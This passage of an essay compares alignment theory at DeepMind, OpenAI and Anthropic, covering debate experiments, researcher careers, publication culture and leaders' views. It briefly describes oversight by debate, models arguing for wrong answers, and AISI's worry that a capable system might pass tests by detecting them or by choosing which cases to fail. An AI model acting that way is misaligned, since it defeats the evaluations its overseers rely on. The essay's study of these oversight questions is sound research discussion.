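DeepMind also tested debate on language models in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024). Brown-Cohen was one of its eleven authors, all at DeepMind. Each question had two possible answers. Two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and another model chose between the answers. The experiments covered nine tasks with 128 questions each and used about 5 million model calls.

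In three of the tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see, though the judge could verify their quotations from it. In five other text tasks and one with images, the judge had the same information as the debaters. For the text tasks, the table compares debate with the judge answering alone, without the article.

| Judge | Tasks with a hidden article | Text tasks without one |
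|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Debate was worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Debate was better | Debate was better ($p = 0.037$) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Debate was better | No significant difference ($p = 0.1$) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Debate was better | Debate was worse |

The results most relevant to supervising stronger systems are those with GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro as judges on tasks without a hidden article. Both models were weaker than the debaters but could still follow them, and debate helped them slightly or not at all. The one positive result ($p = 0.037$) is weak evidence, because four independent tests would produce at least one $p$-value that low about 14% of the time even if debate made no difference. On the image task, the difference was not significant ($p = 0.11$).

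The judge was more accurate with debate than with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge questions it. That comparison favors debate, because the experimenters made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. A more realistic version let the model choose which answer to defend. It chose correctly on 88% of questions with a hidden article, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of those with images. When a consultant chose wrongly, the judge usually believed it. When an opponent argued the other side, the judge was much better at noticing the model's error, but slightly less accurate when the model was right.

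In 2024, Shah and colleagues acknowledged that debate had fallen short of their theoretical expectations. It should have been about as good as letting the judge read the article, but it was significantly worse. Debate also gave weak judges no advantage on tasks without a hidden article, and stronger debaters improved the judges' accuracy only a little. The team thought the debaters argued well but the models were bad at judging, so it planned to train the judges first and then the debaters.

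Training matters because the theorems describe debaters that have learned the best strategies, whereas Kenton and colleagues only prompted existing models to debate. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023) approached this gap theoretically, with learning methods for games that have too many strategies to list.

DeepMind has not published the results of its training plan. Shah and Farquhar wrote in July 2026 that most of the team's work on this kind of oversight consists of unpublished debate experiments. The team has published a related study in which people checked facts in AI output. Evidence gathered by an AI helped them a lot, but also seeing the AI's reasoning and confidence could make them trust it too much. If the same happens with debates, a better-trained debater could make some human judges less accurate.

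### Whether debate theory outlasted Irving at DeepMind

Irving joined OpenAI in 2017 and was still there in early 2019. LawZero's *Geoffrey Irving* lists his later posts as head of DeepMind's Scalable Alignment Team and then chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Much of his research at DeepMind was experimental, including work around 2022 on Sparrow, a model trained mainly to answer factual questions. DeepMind's first theorem on debate came in late 2023, so the theory did not resume as soon as he arrived.

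| Year | Result | Authors' employers |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Optimal debaters can settle any problem in PSPACE | OpenAI |
| 2020 | Cross-examination and the obfuscated arguments problem | OpenAI |
| 2023 | Doubly-efficient debate | DeepMind |
| 2025 | Prover-estimator debate | DeepMind and AISI |
| 2026 | Corrected theorem for prover-estimator debate | DeepMind, two universities and Resolution, Irving's new organisation |

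Irving probably needed colleagues to write the 2023 paper, whose proofs draw on complexity theory, a specialised field. He could bring the question with him to DeepMind, which already employed people who could help answer it. Both of his co-authors, Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras, worked there.

Irving then left for Britain's AI Safety Institute, as it was called at the time. In *Why I joined AISI*, he said he moved because coordination was important and under-resourced, though he still thought technical safety work critically important. He also told 80,000 Hours that policy was the main attraction. Neither reason suggests that DeepMind had stopped supporting theory, so his departure is a better test than one caused by a dispute over research, where the theory might already have been in trouble.

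By that test, DeepMind's debate theory survived. In 2024, Shah and colleagues mentioned unpublished work that they hoped would let an honest debater succeed without writing out the full argument. This was probably prover-estimator debate, which appeared the following year. Brown-Cohen and Piliouras still list DeepMind as their employer in the paper's 2026 revision.

But Irving was also an author of that paper and did his part at AISI. He kept helping DeepMind after he stopped working there, and every debate protocol in the table has him or Christiano as an author. So the theory has survived a change of employer, but DeepMind has not yet shown that the theory can continue without its original inventors. Theory is also a small part of the oversight team's work, since so much effort now goes into experiments.

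Irving continued his theoretical work at AISI, which also began funding other people's alignment research. The AI Security Institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025) introduced a fund of more than £15 million, which had grown to £30 million by 2026. Irving then left because his partner wanted to return to the United States.

In 2026 he co-founded Resolution, a non-profit that combines theory with experiments, together with Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau from AISI's alignment team and researchers from Timaeus, a group that studies the mathematics of learning. In their founding post, they explain that they considered joining an AI company but decided against it, partly because they wanted to be free to speak out if alignment proved too hard, and partly because they thought urgent work on current systems would draw them away from theory.

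Irving challenged the usual account of DeepMind when he told 80,000 Hours that AI laboratories do hardly any theory, and he made no exception for DeepMind. He thinks experiments have worked so well in machine learning for so long that the laboratories find it hard to do anything else. He has a reason to stress this, since Resolution is trying to raise $100–150 million to fill the gap. But he has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, and his description is compatible with the narrower claim that DeepMind does more theory than its competitors, even if it does very little.

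### Leike, Christiano and Amodei

Jan Leike, once Hutter's student, changed his type of research before he left DeepMind. In 2018, a year after the gridworlds, he was first author of a DeepMind paper on reward modelling, written with Everitt, Legg and others. It proposed using AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems, which is closely related to debate. The paper set out a research direction rather than a theorem. After moving to OpenAI, he co-wrote a 2022 paper on language models that criticise answers to help human evaluators. He went to Anthropic after OpenAI's Superalignment team ended.

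Leike made much of his shift from theory to experiment at DeepMind, the laboratory known for theory, so OpenAI cannot account for all of it. DeepMind's theory of agents continued without him because Everitt and others were still working on it. At OpenAI, he took over a team that had just lost its main theorist, and the team's work on oversight became mostly experimental.

That theorist was Paul Christiano, whose theory work moved with him from OpenAI to the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Resolution's founders name ARC as one of the theory organisations that are now expanding. OpenAI's work on debate protocols seems to have ended. When Brown-Cohen and colleagues reviewed earlier debate theory, they named two main papers, the original from OpenAI and DeepMind's from 2023.

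Christiano's theoretical work at OpenAI was at least partly his own choice, since OpenAI could have kept him busy with experiments. Irving recalls that in the summer of 2017 Christiano and Alec Radford, another OpenAI researcher, tried to train language models with human feedback, a method that didn't work then but later became standard.

Dario Amodei, the third author of the original debate paper, co-founded Anthropic and could influence its research more than Irving or Christiano could influence OpenAI's, yet Anthropic has no comparable series of theorems about debate. Irving told 80,000 Hours that he and Amodei already disagreed in 2018 or 2019 about whether a model trained to behave well would keep behaving well as it became more capable. Amodei expected that it would, while Irving doubted it. Someone with Amodei's expectation has less reason to spend years proving theorems about oversight.

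### How much the moves can establish

OpenAI's debate paper had three authors, and all of them left the company. DeepMind's 2023 paper also had three, but only one left, and he went on working with the other two. The comparison between the two laboratories is therefore uneven, because a laboratory that keeps two-thirds of a small team will probably keep publishing, whatever its managers think of theory.

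OpenAI did, in a sense, hire a replacement. Scott Aaronson, who devised the watermark, came from the field that debate theory draws on. OpenAI was evidently willing to pay for theory, but Aaronson was one theorist on a limited stay, and he did not restart the work his predecessors had left.

People also choose employers that suit plans they already have. Irving went to AISI because he wanted to influence policy, and he helped found Resolution because he wanted to do theory outside a company. His work in each place therefore reflects his plans as much as the institutions. Separating the two influences would require cases in which people changed employer for reasons unrelated to their research. Irving's return to the United States is the closest to such a case, but he then helped create his next employer, so it doesn't show how an existing laboratory would have treated him.

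There are also very few cases. If each laboratory had an even chance of continuing its debate theory after losing an author, DeepMind would continue and OpenAI would stop one time in four by luck alone. But the moves are evidence against the idea that a company as a whole is interested in theory, since the work at both laboratories depended on two or three people at a time. At DeepMind, those people are now Brown-Cohen and Piliouras, and their departure would test the laboratory's commitment far more than Irving's did.

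## Publication culture and research careers

Everitt, Brown-Cohen and Piliouras do work that universities normally fund. People often conflate two explanations for why DeepMind funded it instead: that the company valued peer-reviewed papers, and that it had posts and promotions for the people who wrote them. But a laboratory can publish its engineers' discoveries without hiring theorists, or hire theorists and keep their results private.

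The publication argument assumes that DeepMind wanted papers in respected conferences and journals, that it wanted them more than OpenAI and Anthropic did, and that alignment theory could produce them with few resources. The careers argument assumes that papers helped people join and climb DeepMind's research scientist ladder, a separate career track for researchers with its own grades and promotion criteria, while OpenAI and Anthropic judged scientists and engineers by much the same standard.

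### Research posts at DeepMind before the merger

By early 2018, DeepMind had separate roles for research scientists and research engineers. Jan Leike, then a research scientist there, described the arrangement in *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). He said employers usually wanted researchers to have a doctorate, but not necessarily research engineers. DeepMind's engineers helped with implementation, which left scientists more time for conceptual questions. This arrangement helps theorists in particular, because a laboratory can hire someone who writes mediocre code if a colleague writes good code.

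In 2022, *DeepMind is hiring for the Scalable Alignment and Alignment Teams* said that scientists were expected to have more research experience and a longer record of papers than engineers, though it called the boundary blurry. Rohin Shah, answering questions below the notice, could imagine hiring someone who was "kinda bad" at the coding interview but excellent at conceptual reasoning, because the Alignment team had many mainly conceptual projects. He still wanted applicants to know some machine learning, since he didn't trust conceptual reasoning without it.

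To start a project, a member of that team had to persuade a manager that it would reduce existential risk about as well as the alternatives and then find enough collaborators, but didn't need a product group to want the result.

In an undated advertisement, *Research Scientist, Alignment*, Google DeepMind invites "empirical, conceptual, or theoretical research" and asks for a doctorate or equivalent experience. In *Senior Research Engineer, Alignment*, it describes the engineer's job as designing, implementing and empirically validating algorithms. Together with the 2022 notice, these advertisements are the best evidence for the careers argument because they make theory part of a scientist's job.

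The evidence that DeepMind selected people for their papers is more mixed. In *Applying for technical roles*, an undated interview that seems to predate the merger, Behbahani, Parkyn and Rosca answer job applicants' questions. Kate Parkyn, who led research and engineering recruitment, says that most new research scientists already have a doctorate, "so we don't over index on publications". Perhaps papers did little to distinguish applicants because they all had some. Mihaela Rosca, a research engineer, adds that engineers often led projects and appeared as first authors.

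DeepMind was at least willing to be known for formal work. When Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) produced their definition of an agent, the company announced it on its blog in a post titled *Discovering when an agent is present in a system*. This is weak evidence of the company's commitment, since a blog post takes little effort and companies publicise many things they would not fund generously.

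Leike's career is evidence against both arguments. He told Wiblin and Harris that he had gone to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to do theory. He then decided that experiments were more valuable, which made DeepMind the better place for him. So one of DeepMind's early safety researchers saw it as a place to get away from theory, and he had begun to turn away from theory before the company's career system could have influenced him.

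### One title for everyone

Anthropic gave all its research and engineering hires the same title, "Member of Technical Staff", according to its 2025 careers page, *Join the team*. The company did not require a doctorate, though about half its technical staff had one, and engineers were often first authors of its papers. A later version of the page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, omits the shared title but repeats the rest.

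OpenAI also used the title "member of technical staff". Its president, Greg Brockman, said in 2023 that the company did not want to "bucket people into researchers and engineers" (*Workday exec trades CTO title for 'member of technical staff' role*). He argues on his blog that great engineers can contribute as much to AI as great researchers. But OpenAI still distinguishes between the two roles. *The AI Roles Continuum* (Piskala, 2026), which compares public job descriptions, finds that OpenAI hires research engineers alongside research scientists and wants the engineers to be comfortable with very large distributed systems.

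A job title alone probably makes little difference. Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, also called its scientists members of technical staff, and it produced information theory. DeepMind's title isn't unusual either. *Research scientist vs. research engineer* describes research scientist as a standard role that typically requires a doctorate, first-author papers or both. Piskala argues that the scientist and engineer roles are converging across the industry, including at DeepMind.

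How a company organises its research seems to matter more. In one job advertisement, Anthropic predicts that the most valuable AI research will be "big science" and describes its staff as a single team working on a few large efforts. In another, it seeks an alignment engineer for "exploratory experimental research". On its careers page, it says it cares about the size of its impact rather than the sophistication of its methods. Even a good two-person paper on causal diagrams would be an odd fit there. DeepMind's Alignment team, by contrast, was running many small projects at once in 2022.

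Most of these statements from Anthropic are recent or undated, so they may describe an existing preference for experiments. The company has had that preference since at least 2021, when it said it would spend its first funding on computationally intensive research. A shortage of trained researchers does not plausibly explain the preference, since so many of the staff have doctorates.

### What nobody has published about promotions

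DeepMind does not appear to have made its promotion criteria public. Job advertisements show who could be hired but can't show what earned anyone a promotion. Piskala mentions that scientists may have higher rank or pay than engineers. In a more recent advertisement, *Research Scientist, Reinforcement Learning*, DeepMind says the team aims for "scientific or product impact", which is broad enough that a manager could choose whether to reward theoretical work.

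In *Applying for technical roles*, Feryal Behbahani, a research scientist, describes how DeepMind divided projects into measurable milestones of about three to six weeks. This system suits an experiment with a known series of steps, but it is not obviously good for theorists. A proof is harder to schedule because nobody knows beforehand how long it will take to find out whether a claim is true, although a theorist could make a definition or a special case the next milestone.

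The claim that DeepMind promoted people for theory is a guess, although documents support the claim that it had posts for theorists. A proper test would compare how quickly people like Everitt and Krakovna were promoted with how quickly their experimental colleagues were, adjusting for experience and number of papers, but no such comparison exists.

### Why formal work suits a laboratory that rewards papers

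A shortage of computing power can push people towards theory in one company and away from it in another, depending on what earns researchers credit. Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers but only enough computing power for 20 of them to run large experiments. If papers earn credit, the other 80 have a good reason to consider theory, which they can do on a laptop. If only improvements to the company's main model earn credit, they would do better to help with the large experiments.

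Some theory papers include experiments, but these tend to be small. MacDermott and colleagues, for example, proved properties of their measure of goal-directedness and needed only small-scale experiments to demonstrate their algorithms.

Theory is also easier to share with students because it gives away few product secrets. A company has good reasons not to give outsiders access to an unreleased model, but it can safely discuss a definition with them. One person can also prove a theorem during a doctorate, and students need publications as much as research scientists do. The company's researcher gains co-authors whose salaries or grants the company doesn't fund.

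### The Causal Incentives Working Group

The clearest example of this arrangement is the Causal Incentives Working Group, which produced much of the research on causal influence diagrams. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, its researcher Ryan Carey and DeepMind's Everitt founded the group in late 2020 with other researchers from Oxford and the University of Toronto. Carey dates the founding to 2021 in his CV.

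The table counts papers from 2021 onwards on the Causal Incentives Working Group's list, plus the goal-directedness paper by MacDermott and colleagues, which the list omits. The fourth column counts first authors who were group members at Oxford or Imperial College London in July 2023.

| Year | Papers | Everitt an author | First author at Oxford or Imperial | Where they appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
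| 2021 | 5 | 5 | 2 | AAAI (2), AAMAS, SciPy, *Synthese* |
| 2022 | 4 | 3 | 0 | AAAI (3), NeurIPS |
| 2023 | 6 | 5 | 5 | *Artificial Intelligence* (2), NeurIPS, UAI, TARK, one preprint |
| 2024 | 3 | 3 | 2 | AAMAS, ICLR, NeurIPS |

All but one of the 18 papers appeared at a conference or in a journal. The venues included three large AI conferences, AAAI, NeurIPS and ICLR, and the philosophy journal *Synthese*. The paper on robust agents received an honourable mention for ICLR's outstanding paper award in 2024. This publication record is what one would expect from people who wanted academic credit for their work.

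However, the research began before the group existed. The group's list also includes three papers from 2019 and 2020, all with Everitt as an author, and at least two of them predate the group. The group can therefore help explain why the work grew and continued, but not why it began.

Everitt is an author of 16 of the 18 papers, or four a year, which would be very hard for one person proving theorems alone. Students and other academics made that rate possible. The tutorial *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023) lists 13 group members, of whom only Everitt and Jonathan Richens worked at DeepMind. The group's introductory series, which began with *Introduction to Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, had eight authors, and Everitt was the only DeepMind employee among them.

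The 18 papers are therefore only partly DeepMind's work. Not all of them are alignment theory either, since one is about fairness in predictions and another presents a software package. But the arrangement may help explain why the work lasted. DeepMind could support an active research programme for the cost of employing one or two scientists, which is easier to justify in a budget than paying for a team of 13.

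The university members could also do this research without DeepMind. A 2023 paper on agents that forget what they knew earlier won a best paper award at TARK, a conference on reasoning about knowledge, and none of its authors worked at the company. If DeepMind had left the collaboration, some of this theory would probably have continued in Oxford and at Imperial, under other names and perhaps more slowly.

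### Whether Oxford and London made the difference

Nine of the group's 13 members in 2023 were at Oxford or a London university. DeepMind's offices were in central London, and Shah wrote in 2022 that the company did not allow fully remote work. A student in Oxford could meet Everitt in person far more easily than one in California. DeepMind had also drawn staff and collaborators from FHI before the group existed. Leike was a postdoctoral researcher at FHI for about six months before he joined DeepMind, and Armstrong worked in Oxford when he and Orseau wrote about interruptions.

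Being near good universities does not seem enough to explain the difference, because OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, within easy reach of Berkeley and Stanford. Berkeley even has the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which specialises in making AI systems pursue human goals. CHAI's *Rohin Shah* records that Shah joined the centre in the fourth year of his doctorate and later went to DeepMind. He ended up in London, although OpenAI was much nearer, as Anthropic would be once it opened in 2021.

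Carey was a research engineering intern at OpenAI in 2018, before he joined FHI's staff and founded the group with Everitt. He interned at DeepMind only in 2022. OpenAI had met one of the group's founders first, but it seems to have lacked a colleague who wanted to spend several years on causal models of agents. Anthropic would have been less likely to meet such a student through an internship, because both versions of its careers page rule internships out, although it does work with junior researchers through a fellowship programme.

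The group also became less concentrated in Oxford and London. By the time Richens and Everitt presented their theorem in May 2024, seven of the group's 13 members were at Oxford or a London university, down from nine, and new members had joined from Chalmers in Sweden and the University of Chicago. FHI closed in April 2024, but DeepMind still published its theorem about general agents in 2025, which suggests that it no longer depended on the institute. This is weak evidence, because Carey had left FHI in 2022 and the students belonged to university departments that stayed open.

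Nearby universities probably made the collaboration easier and helped it find students. But they look more like a resource that Everitt used well than an independent cause, since a laboratory in San Francisco had similar resources and did not use them this way.

### Google Brain and FAIR

If a publication culture were enough to produce alignment theory, Google Brain and FAIR should also have produced plenty. Both were industrial laboratories that employed research scientists and published heavily at the same conferences as DeepMind. FAIR, which Facebook (now Meta) founded in 2013, also had close ties to universities. Its first director, Yann LeCun, remained a professor at New York University, and its Paris office trained doctoral students jointly with French universities.

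Neither is known for anything comparable to DeepMind's series on idealised agents. Nobody seems to have systematically counted their alignment theory papers, so a few could have gone unnoticed, but a sustained programme would be hard to miss. Brain contributed to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016 and did a lot of mostly experimental work on robustness.

These laboratories did theoretical work too. Brain's researchers studied the mathematics of very wide neural networks. In 2019 FAIR's researchers helped write *Invariant Risk Minimization*, which used ideas about causation to design predictors that still work when the data change. Richens and Everitt later asked a similar question about robust agents, but *Invariant Risk Minimization* was about making better predictions and did not address whether a system would seek to control its reward. A publication culture gave these researchers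 the freedom to do theory, and they used it on the problems that interested them.

The title of research scientist also doesn't guarantee the kind of job a theorist needs. Piskala quotes a new hire at Meta with that title whose interviews were essentially those for a software engineer and whose job was mainly to write software. That post was in systems and infrastructure rather than at FAIR, so it isn't evidence about FAIR's own career ladder.

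Publication culture is therefore not sufficient. It isn't strictly necessary for a single theorem either, since Kalai published his at OpenAI, which had played down the difference between researchers and engineers. It could still matter for a programme that has to last for years, by giving someone who already cares about alignment a respectable way to keep working on it. Brain's history suggests that this has limits, since the freedom to publish was not enough to keep Amodei and Chris Olah there. Both were at Brain when they helped write *Concrete Problems*, and they later left for OpenAI.

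## Senior patronage and leaders' views of theory

Researchers who are free to publish still need continued funding. According to the patronage argument, Shane Legg or another leader like him kept theorists employed at DeepMind when ordinary budgeting would have moved the money elsewhere. Legg is the obvious candidate because he was a founder and had trained as a theorist.

### What would count as patronage

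Senior patronage means that a leader uses control over posts, resources or access to protect a line of research, which is different from agreeing with it. Suppose a laboratory can fund ten projects and its managers rank a theory project twelfth. If the founder keeps it anyway, the founder is acting as a patron, and another project loses its place. If the managers had ranked it fourth, it would have gone ahead whatever the founder thought of it.

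Good evidence of patronage would therefore include a decision in which theory was about to lose out and someone senior stepped in. Co-authored papers show only agreement. A leader's job title is more useful because it shows that they could have stepped in, but it doesn't show that they did.

### Legg's part at DeepMind

Legg co-wrote the paper on corrupted rewards, the gridworlds paper and *Agent Incentives*, so he agreed with the early work. According to ML Anthology, he also co-wrote *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2021) with Leike, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and two others. That paper is about comparing two reward functions without training an agent on either. But Legg is not an author of DeepMind's main formal papers on agents and debate from 2022 to 2025, so if he supported them, he did so as an executive.

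Legg had authority over safety research by January 2017 at the latest. According to the profile reprinted by NZEdge, the safety work he led produced a "big red button" for switching off misbehaving machines, a popular description of the research on interruption. He was therefore in charge of safety at about the time Orseau was proving theorems about it. There is no sign that anyone wanted to stop Orseau's work. Business Insider named three early safety hires but not the person who chose them.

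Legg was still recruiting in December 2023, when he ended a short talk, *System Two Safety* (Legg, 2023), by inviting listeners to speak to him or Anca Dragan about joining a new safety team that she would lead in the San Francisco Bay Area. In the talk, he proposed to "do the obvious thing". He defined a safe AGI as one at least as ethical as a competent, highly ethical person. He said such a system needs a good model of the world, reliable reasoning and a clear specification of the values it should follow. With all three, developers can build a loop in which the system reasons about its options and picks the most ethical one.

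Legg said he was thinking "a bit like a mathematician", and he started from necessary conditions, but he offered no theorem and asked the audience to tell him what was wrong with the idea. One objection is that the loop works only if the system acts on the values its developers specify, which is much of what alignment theory is about. Legg had written a doctorate on universal AI, but he was not convinced that theorems were the main route to safety. In Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025), he said that no single step would be enough, which leaves room for theory without giving it priority.

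By October 2024 Legg was the safety team's executive sponsor. Rohin Shah and colleagues list him separately from the team's four leaders, Dragan, Shah, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr. An executive sponsor usually represents a team to top management and lets its managers choose projects, but Shah and colleagues don't explain what Legg did in the role.

In their account, the team's "big bets" over the previous 18 months were oversight, testing for dangerous capabilities, and interpretability. Theory was not a separate bet. Debate theory was part of the oversight work, but Everitt's work on causal incentives fell outside all three areas, so it was the sort of project that might need a patron.

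However, the team's managers had their own reasons to keep the causal work. Shah and colleagues say that it informed safety methods that manage an agent's incentives and could help in designing checks on an agent's behaviour over long periods. The same managers stopped investing in the science of deep learning, including the research on grokking, while Legg was their sponsor. If he was protecting theory in general, that would have been a natural time to object. He may have cared only about the theory of agents, but that is a guess.

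Legg's other formal role was on the AGI Safety Council. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes the council as analysing risks from AGI and recommending safety measures. It works with a second council, which reviews research and projects against the company's AI principles. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* still listed Legg as the AGI council's leader in March 2026. The role gave him a say on safety, but neither source suggests that the council allocates research posts.

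None of these accounts describes a case in which Legg saved a theory project. The best evidence of patronage concerns the safety team as a whole. In an interview recorded in December 2025, Shah told Wiblin that DeepMind had employed an AGI safety team since well before he joined. "They didn't need to have it," he said, and the company could have saved the money. He gave DeepMind's founding mission as the reason and mentioned Demis Hassabis, not Legg.

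Hassabis may have had some interest in theory too. According to a newsletter item on the web page *Shane Legg*, Hassabis said he had asked Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, about working on alignment. Nothing came of it, as far as the newsletter's writer could tell.

DeepMind could keep paying for a safety team while hiring fewer theorists like Everitt. Shah also told Wiblin that his team increasingly needed people who would put obvious ideas into practice, rather than people who wanted to find the ideal solution and "write a cool research paper about it".

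### OpenAI's changing safety leadership

OpenAI is useful for comparison because it lost its senior safety leaders twice.

| Period | Senior safety leaders | Formal work |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–2020 | Dario Amodei, with Paul Christiano leading alignment | Debate, iterated amplification, cross-examination |
| 2021 to mid-2023 | Jan Leike | Aaronson's watermark |
| July 2023 to May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever and Leike | Aaronson's stay continued, but most research was experimental |
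| Since May 2024 | Several teams with separate leaders | Kalai's papers of 2025 |

Longterm Wiki's *Dario Amodei*, an unofficial profile, lists Amodei's last post at OpenAI as vice-president of research. That post would have let him protect theorists as a team leader could not. He left at the end of 2020 and Christiano left soon after, so OpenAI lost a possible patron and its main theorist at almost the same time. The series of papers on debate protocols then stopped, but either departure could explain that.

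The Superalignment team is a better test, because no earlier safety team at OpenAI had such senior backing. OpenAI formed it in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Leike. In November he joined the board's attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, and lost his own board seat when Altman returned. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

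The team's decline is roughly what one would expect after the loss of a patron. Sutskever lost influence, the team had trouble getting what OpenAI had promised, and it was disbanded within a year of its founding. But its best-known paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), was experimental. The paper used a small language model to supervise a much larger one and measured how much of the larger model's ability this could still bring out. Sutskever's backing mostly supported such research. The promised computing power was also more useful to experimenters, since theorists need very little of it.

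In 2025, the research consultancy Arb Research listed OpenAI's safety teams and found "No named successor to Superalignment." *Hello World*, the first post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, describes alignment and safety research as the shared work of many teams. Kalai published his two theoretical papers in this period, so a company can produce occasional theory without a known patron.

### OpenAI's case for experiments

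OpenAI's leaders also had an argument for spending their effort on experiments. Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu set it out in OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022):

1. Nobody knows an alignment method that would keep working however capable AI becomes, and finding one is probably very difficult.
2. A laboratory can instead build an AI system that does alignment research faster and better than people can.
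3. Such a system only needs human-level ability in the relevant fields, so it should be easier to align than a general-purpose system or one much smarter than people.
4. People can check its research, because judging research is easier than producing it.

If this is right, a laboratory should become good at training the models it already has, and it can leave the hardest theoretical questions to later AI systems.

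Early results made the plan attractive. OpenAI had trained a set of models called InstructGPT to follow instructions, using about 20,000 hours of human feedback and less than 2% of the computing power it took to train GPT-3. People preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a model 100 times larger. Anyone proposing to spend a year on proofs would have struggled to promise comparable results.

The fourth step is the most doubtful. Barnes and Christiano had already described the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, and AI-written research could also contain errors that nobody can find. Proofs are easier to check than most research, but someone must still judge whether a theorem's assumptions fit real systems.

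Leike, Schulman and Wu also admitted that the least capable system able to help with alignment might already be too dangerous to use, and that lessons from current models might not carry over if AI changed abruptly. They said OpenAI was investing too little in robustness and interpretability, but didn't mention theory. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* quotes a further worry that Leike had raised in March 2022. He noted that alignment experiments take up a researcher's time in much the same way as ordinary machine learning research, so a system that can do alignment experiments may already be automating machine learning research.

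All three left OpenAI in 2024, but the company continued to prefer experiments. *How we think about safety and alignment*, which OpenAI wrote after the Superalignment team disbanded, says the company learns "from iterative deployment rather than just theoretical principles." Iterative deployment means releasing increasingly capable systems and learning from how people use each one.

OpenAI says it once expected AGI to arrive as a sudden jump and now expects a series of steadily more useful systems. A proof that didn't depend on past tests would be very valuable after a sudden jump, because developers would face a system unlike any they had tested. If progress is gradual, each system resembles the last, so developers can learn much more from experiments. OpenAI adds, however, that evidence from earlier models may not settle how later ones will behave.

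### Anthropic's founders

Anthropic is the hardest case to explain by patronage. Its founders cared enough about safety to start a company, and they controlled what it worked on from the start. If such leaders were enough to produce alignment theory, Anthropic should have produced a lot of it.

Anthropic's leaders gave their reasons for choosing experiments in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). They think science rarely moves quickly without close contact with the thing it studies. AI systems could take too many forms, and fail in too many ways, for anyone to work through them all "from the armchair alone". Someone who tries may spend years on problems that never arise and miss real ones.

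They give two examples from machine learning. Researchers long assumed, on theoretical grounds, that neural networks might get stuck in local minima while learning. A local minimum is a setting that no small change can improve, even though a much better setting exists elsewhere. This problem turned out to matter far less than expected. Adversarial examples, by contrast, surprised researchers. These are inputs with tiny changes, often invisible to people, that make a network give the wrong answer.

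The examples are fair, but they count more against informal expectations than against proofs. The fear of local minima was a guess, informed by theory, about large networks, and no one had proved that training them would fail. A theorem about incentives has explicit assumptions, so a reader can at least check whether they hold, though Anthropic's stronger point is that they often don't.

Anthropic's founders had also learned from experience to trust measurement. In 2019 several of them worked out scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves when developers make it larger and train it on more data. They then led the training of GPT-3, partly because of those results. They thought AI might transform society within a decade, which would leave little time for a slow line of research.

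Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said in a written statement to the US Senate that a major reason the company exists is that safety research needs the most advanced models. Someone who wants to prove theorems about ideal agents doesn't need such models, and so has less need of a company like Anthropic.

Anthropic said that good experiments often make better theoretical work possible, but none of the six research directions it listed was a theory of agents. Its "big, risky bet" among them was mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks, which it expected to be very difficult. Chris Olah, a leading figure in that field, is one of Anthropic's founders. He had a long-term research programme, as Legg did at DeepMind, but his interest was in trained networks.

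The preference seems to have lasted. Anthropic's later job advertisements are still for experimental researchers, and its clearest recent support for theory has been funding for work outside the company.

### The theorists' reply

Theorists object that experiments show only how a system behaves today, and that a capable system might behave well because it detects that it is being tested. Anthropic accepts much of this. It wrote in 2023 that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until systems became very powerful. It responded by studying the inside of the model, whereas theorists want to prove limits on what a training method can produce.

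Irving's former team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in its research agenda that a low failure rate may be less reassuring than it looks, because standard theory treats failures as random, whereas an advanced system might be able to choose them.

Suppose a system makes a million decisions, ten of which could lead to disaster, and its developers establish that it fails at most once in a thousand decisions. If failures are random, the chance that at least one of the ten goes wrong is

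$$1 - 0.999^{10} \approx 1\%.$$

A system that chooses which cases to get wrong could fail all ten and get everything else right. Its failure rate would be one in 100,000, a hundred times lower than the developers required.

The example is a problem for existing theory as well as for tests, and AISI wants new theory to deal with it. It also wants to show that real training would reach the behaviour that the theorems describe, but it expects theory to be only one part of the argument that a system is safe. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* says that high confidence will take formal guarantees as well as observations. The institute hopes to find definitions that make many problems in AI security manageable, as the single concept of entropy did in information theory.

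Theory can also help a laboratory decide which experiments to skip. Aran Nayebi, a machine learning researcher, complained at an AISI conference that current approaches have "hardly any theoretical guarantees". Nayebi (2025) looks for results that rule out whole approaches even under ideal conditions, so that researchers can concentrate on the remaining ones. A related worry is that a laboratory that trusts experiments most will tend to choose problems that experiments can solve.

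The strongest practical reply to the theorists is that time is limited. In a LessWrong discussion of *OpenAI's Alignment Plans*, one commenter wrote that proving an AGI safe before building anything would be great if humanity had "strong coordination abilities and unlimited time." This is a good reply to people who want proofs first, but AISI isn't asking for that. OpenAI's and Anthropic's arguments justify doing mostly experiments much better than they justify doing almost no theory, especially since a few theorists cost so little compared with training a large model.

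### Paying for theory elsewhere

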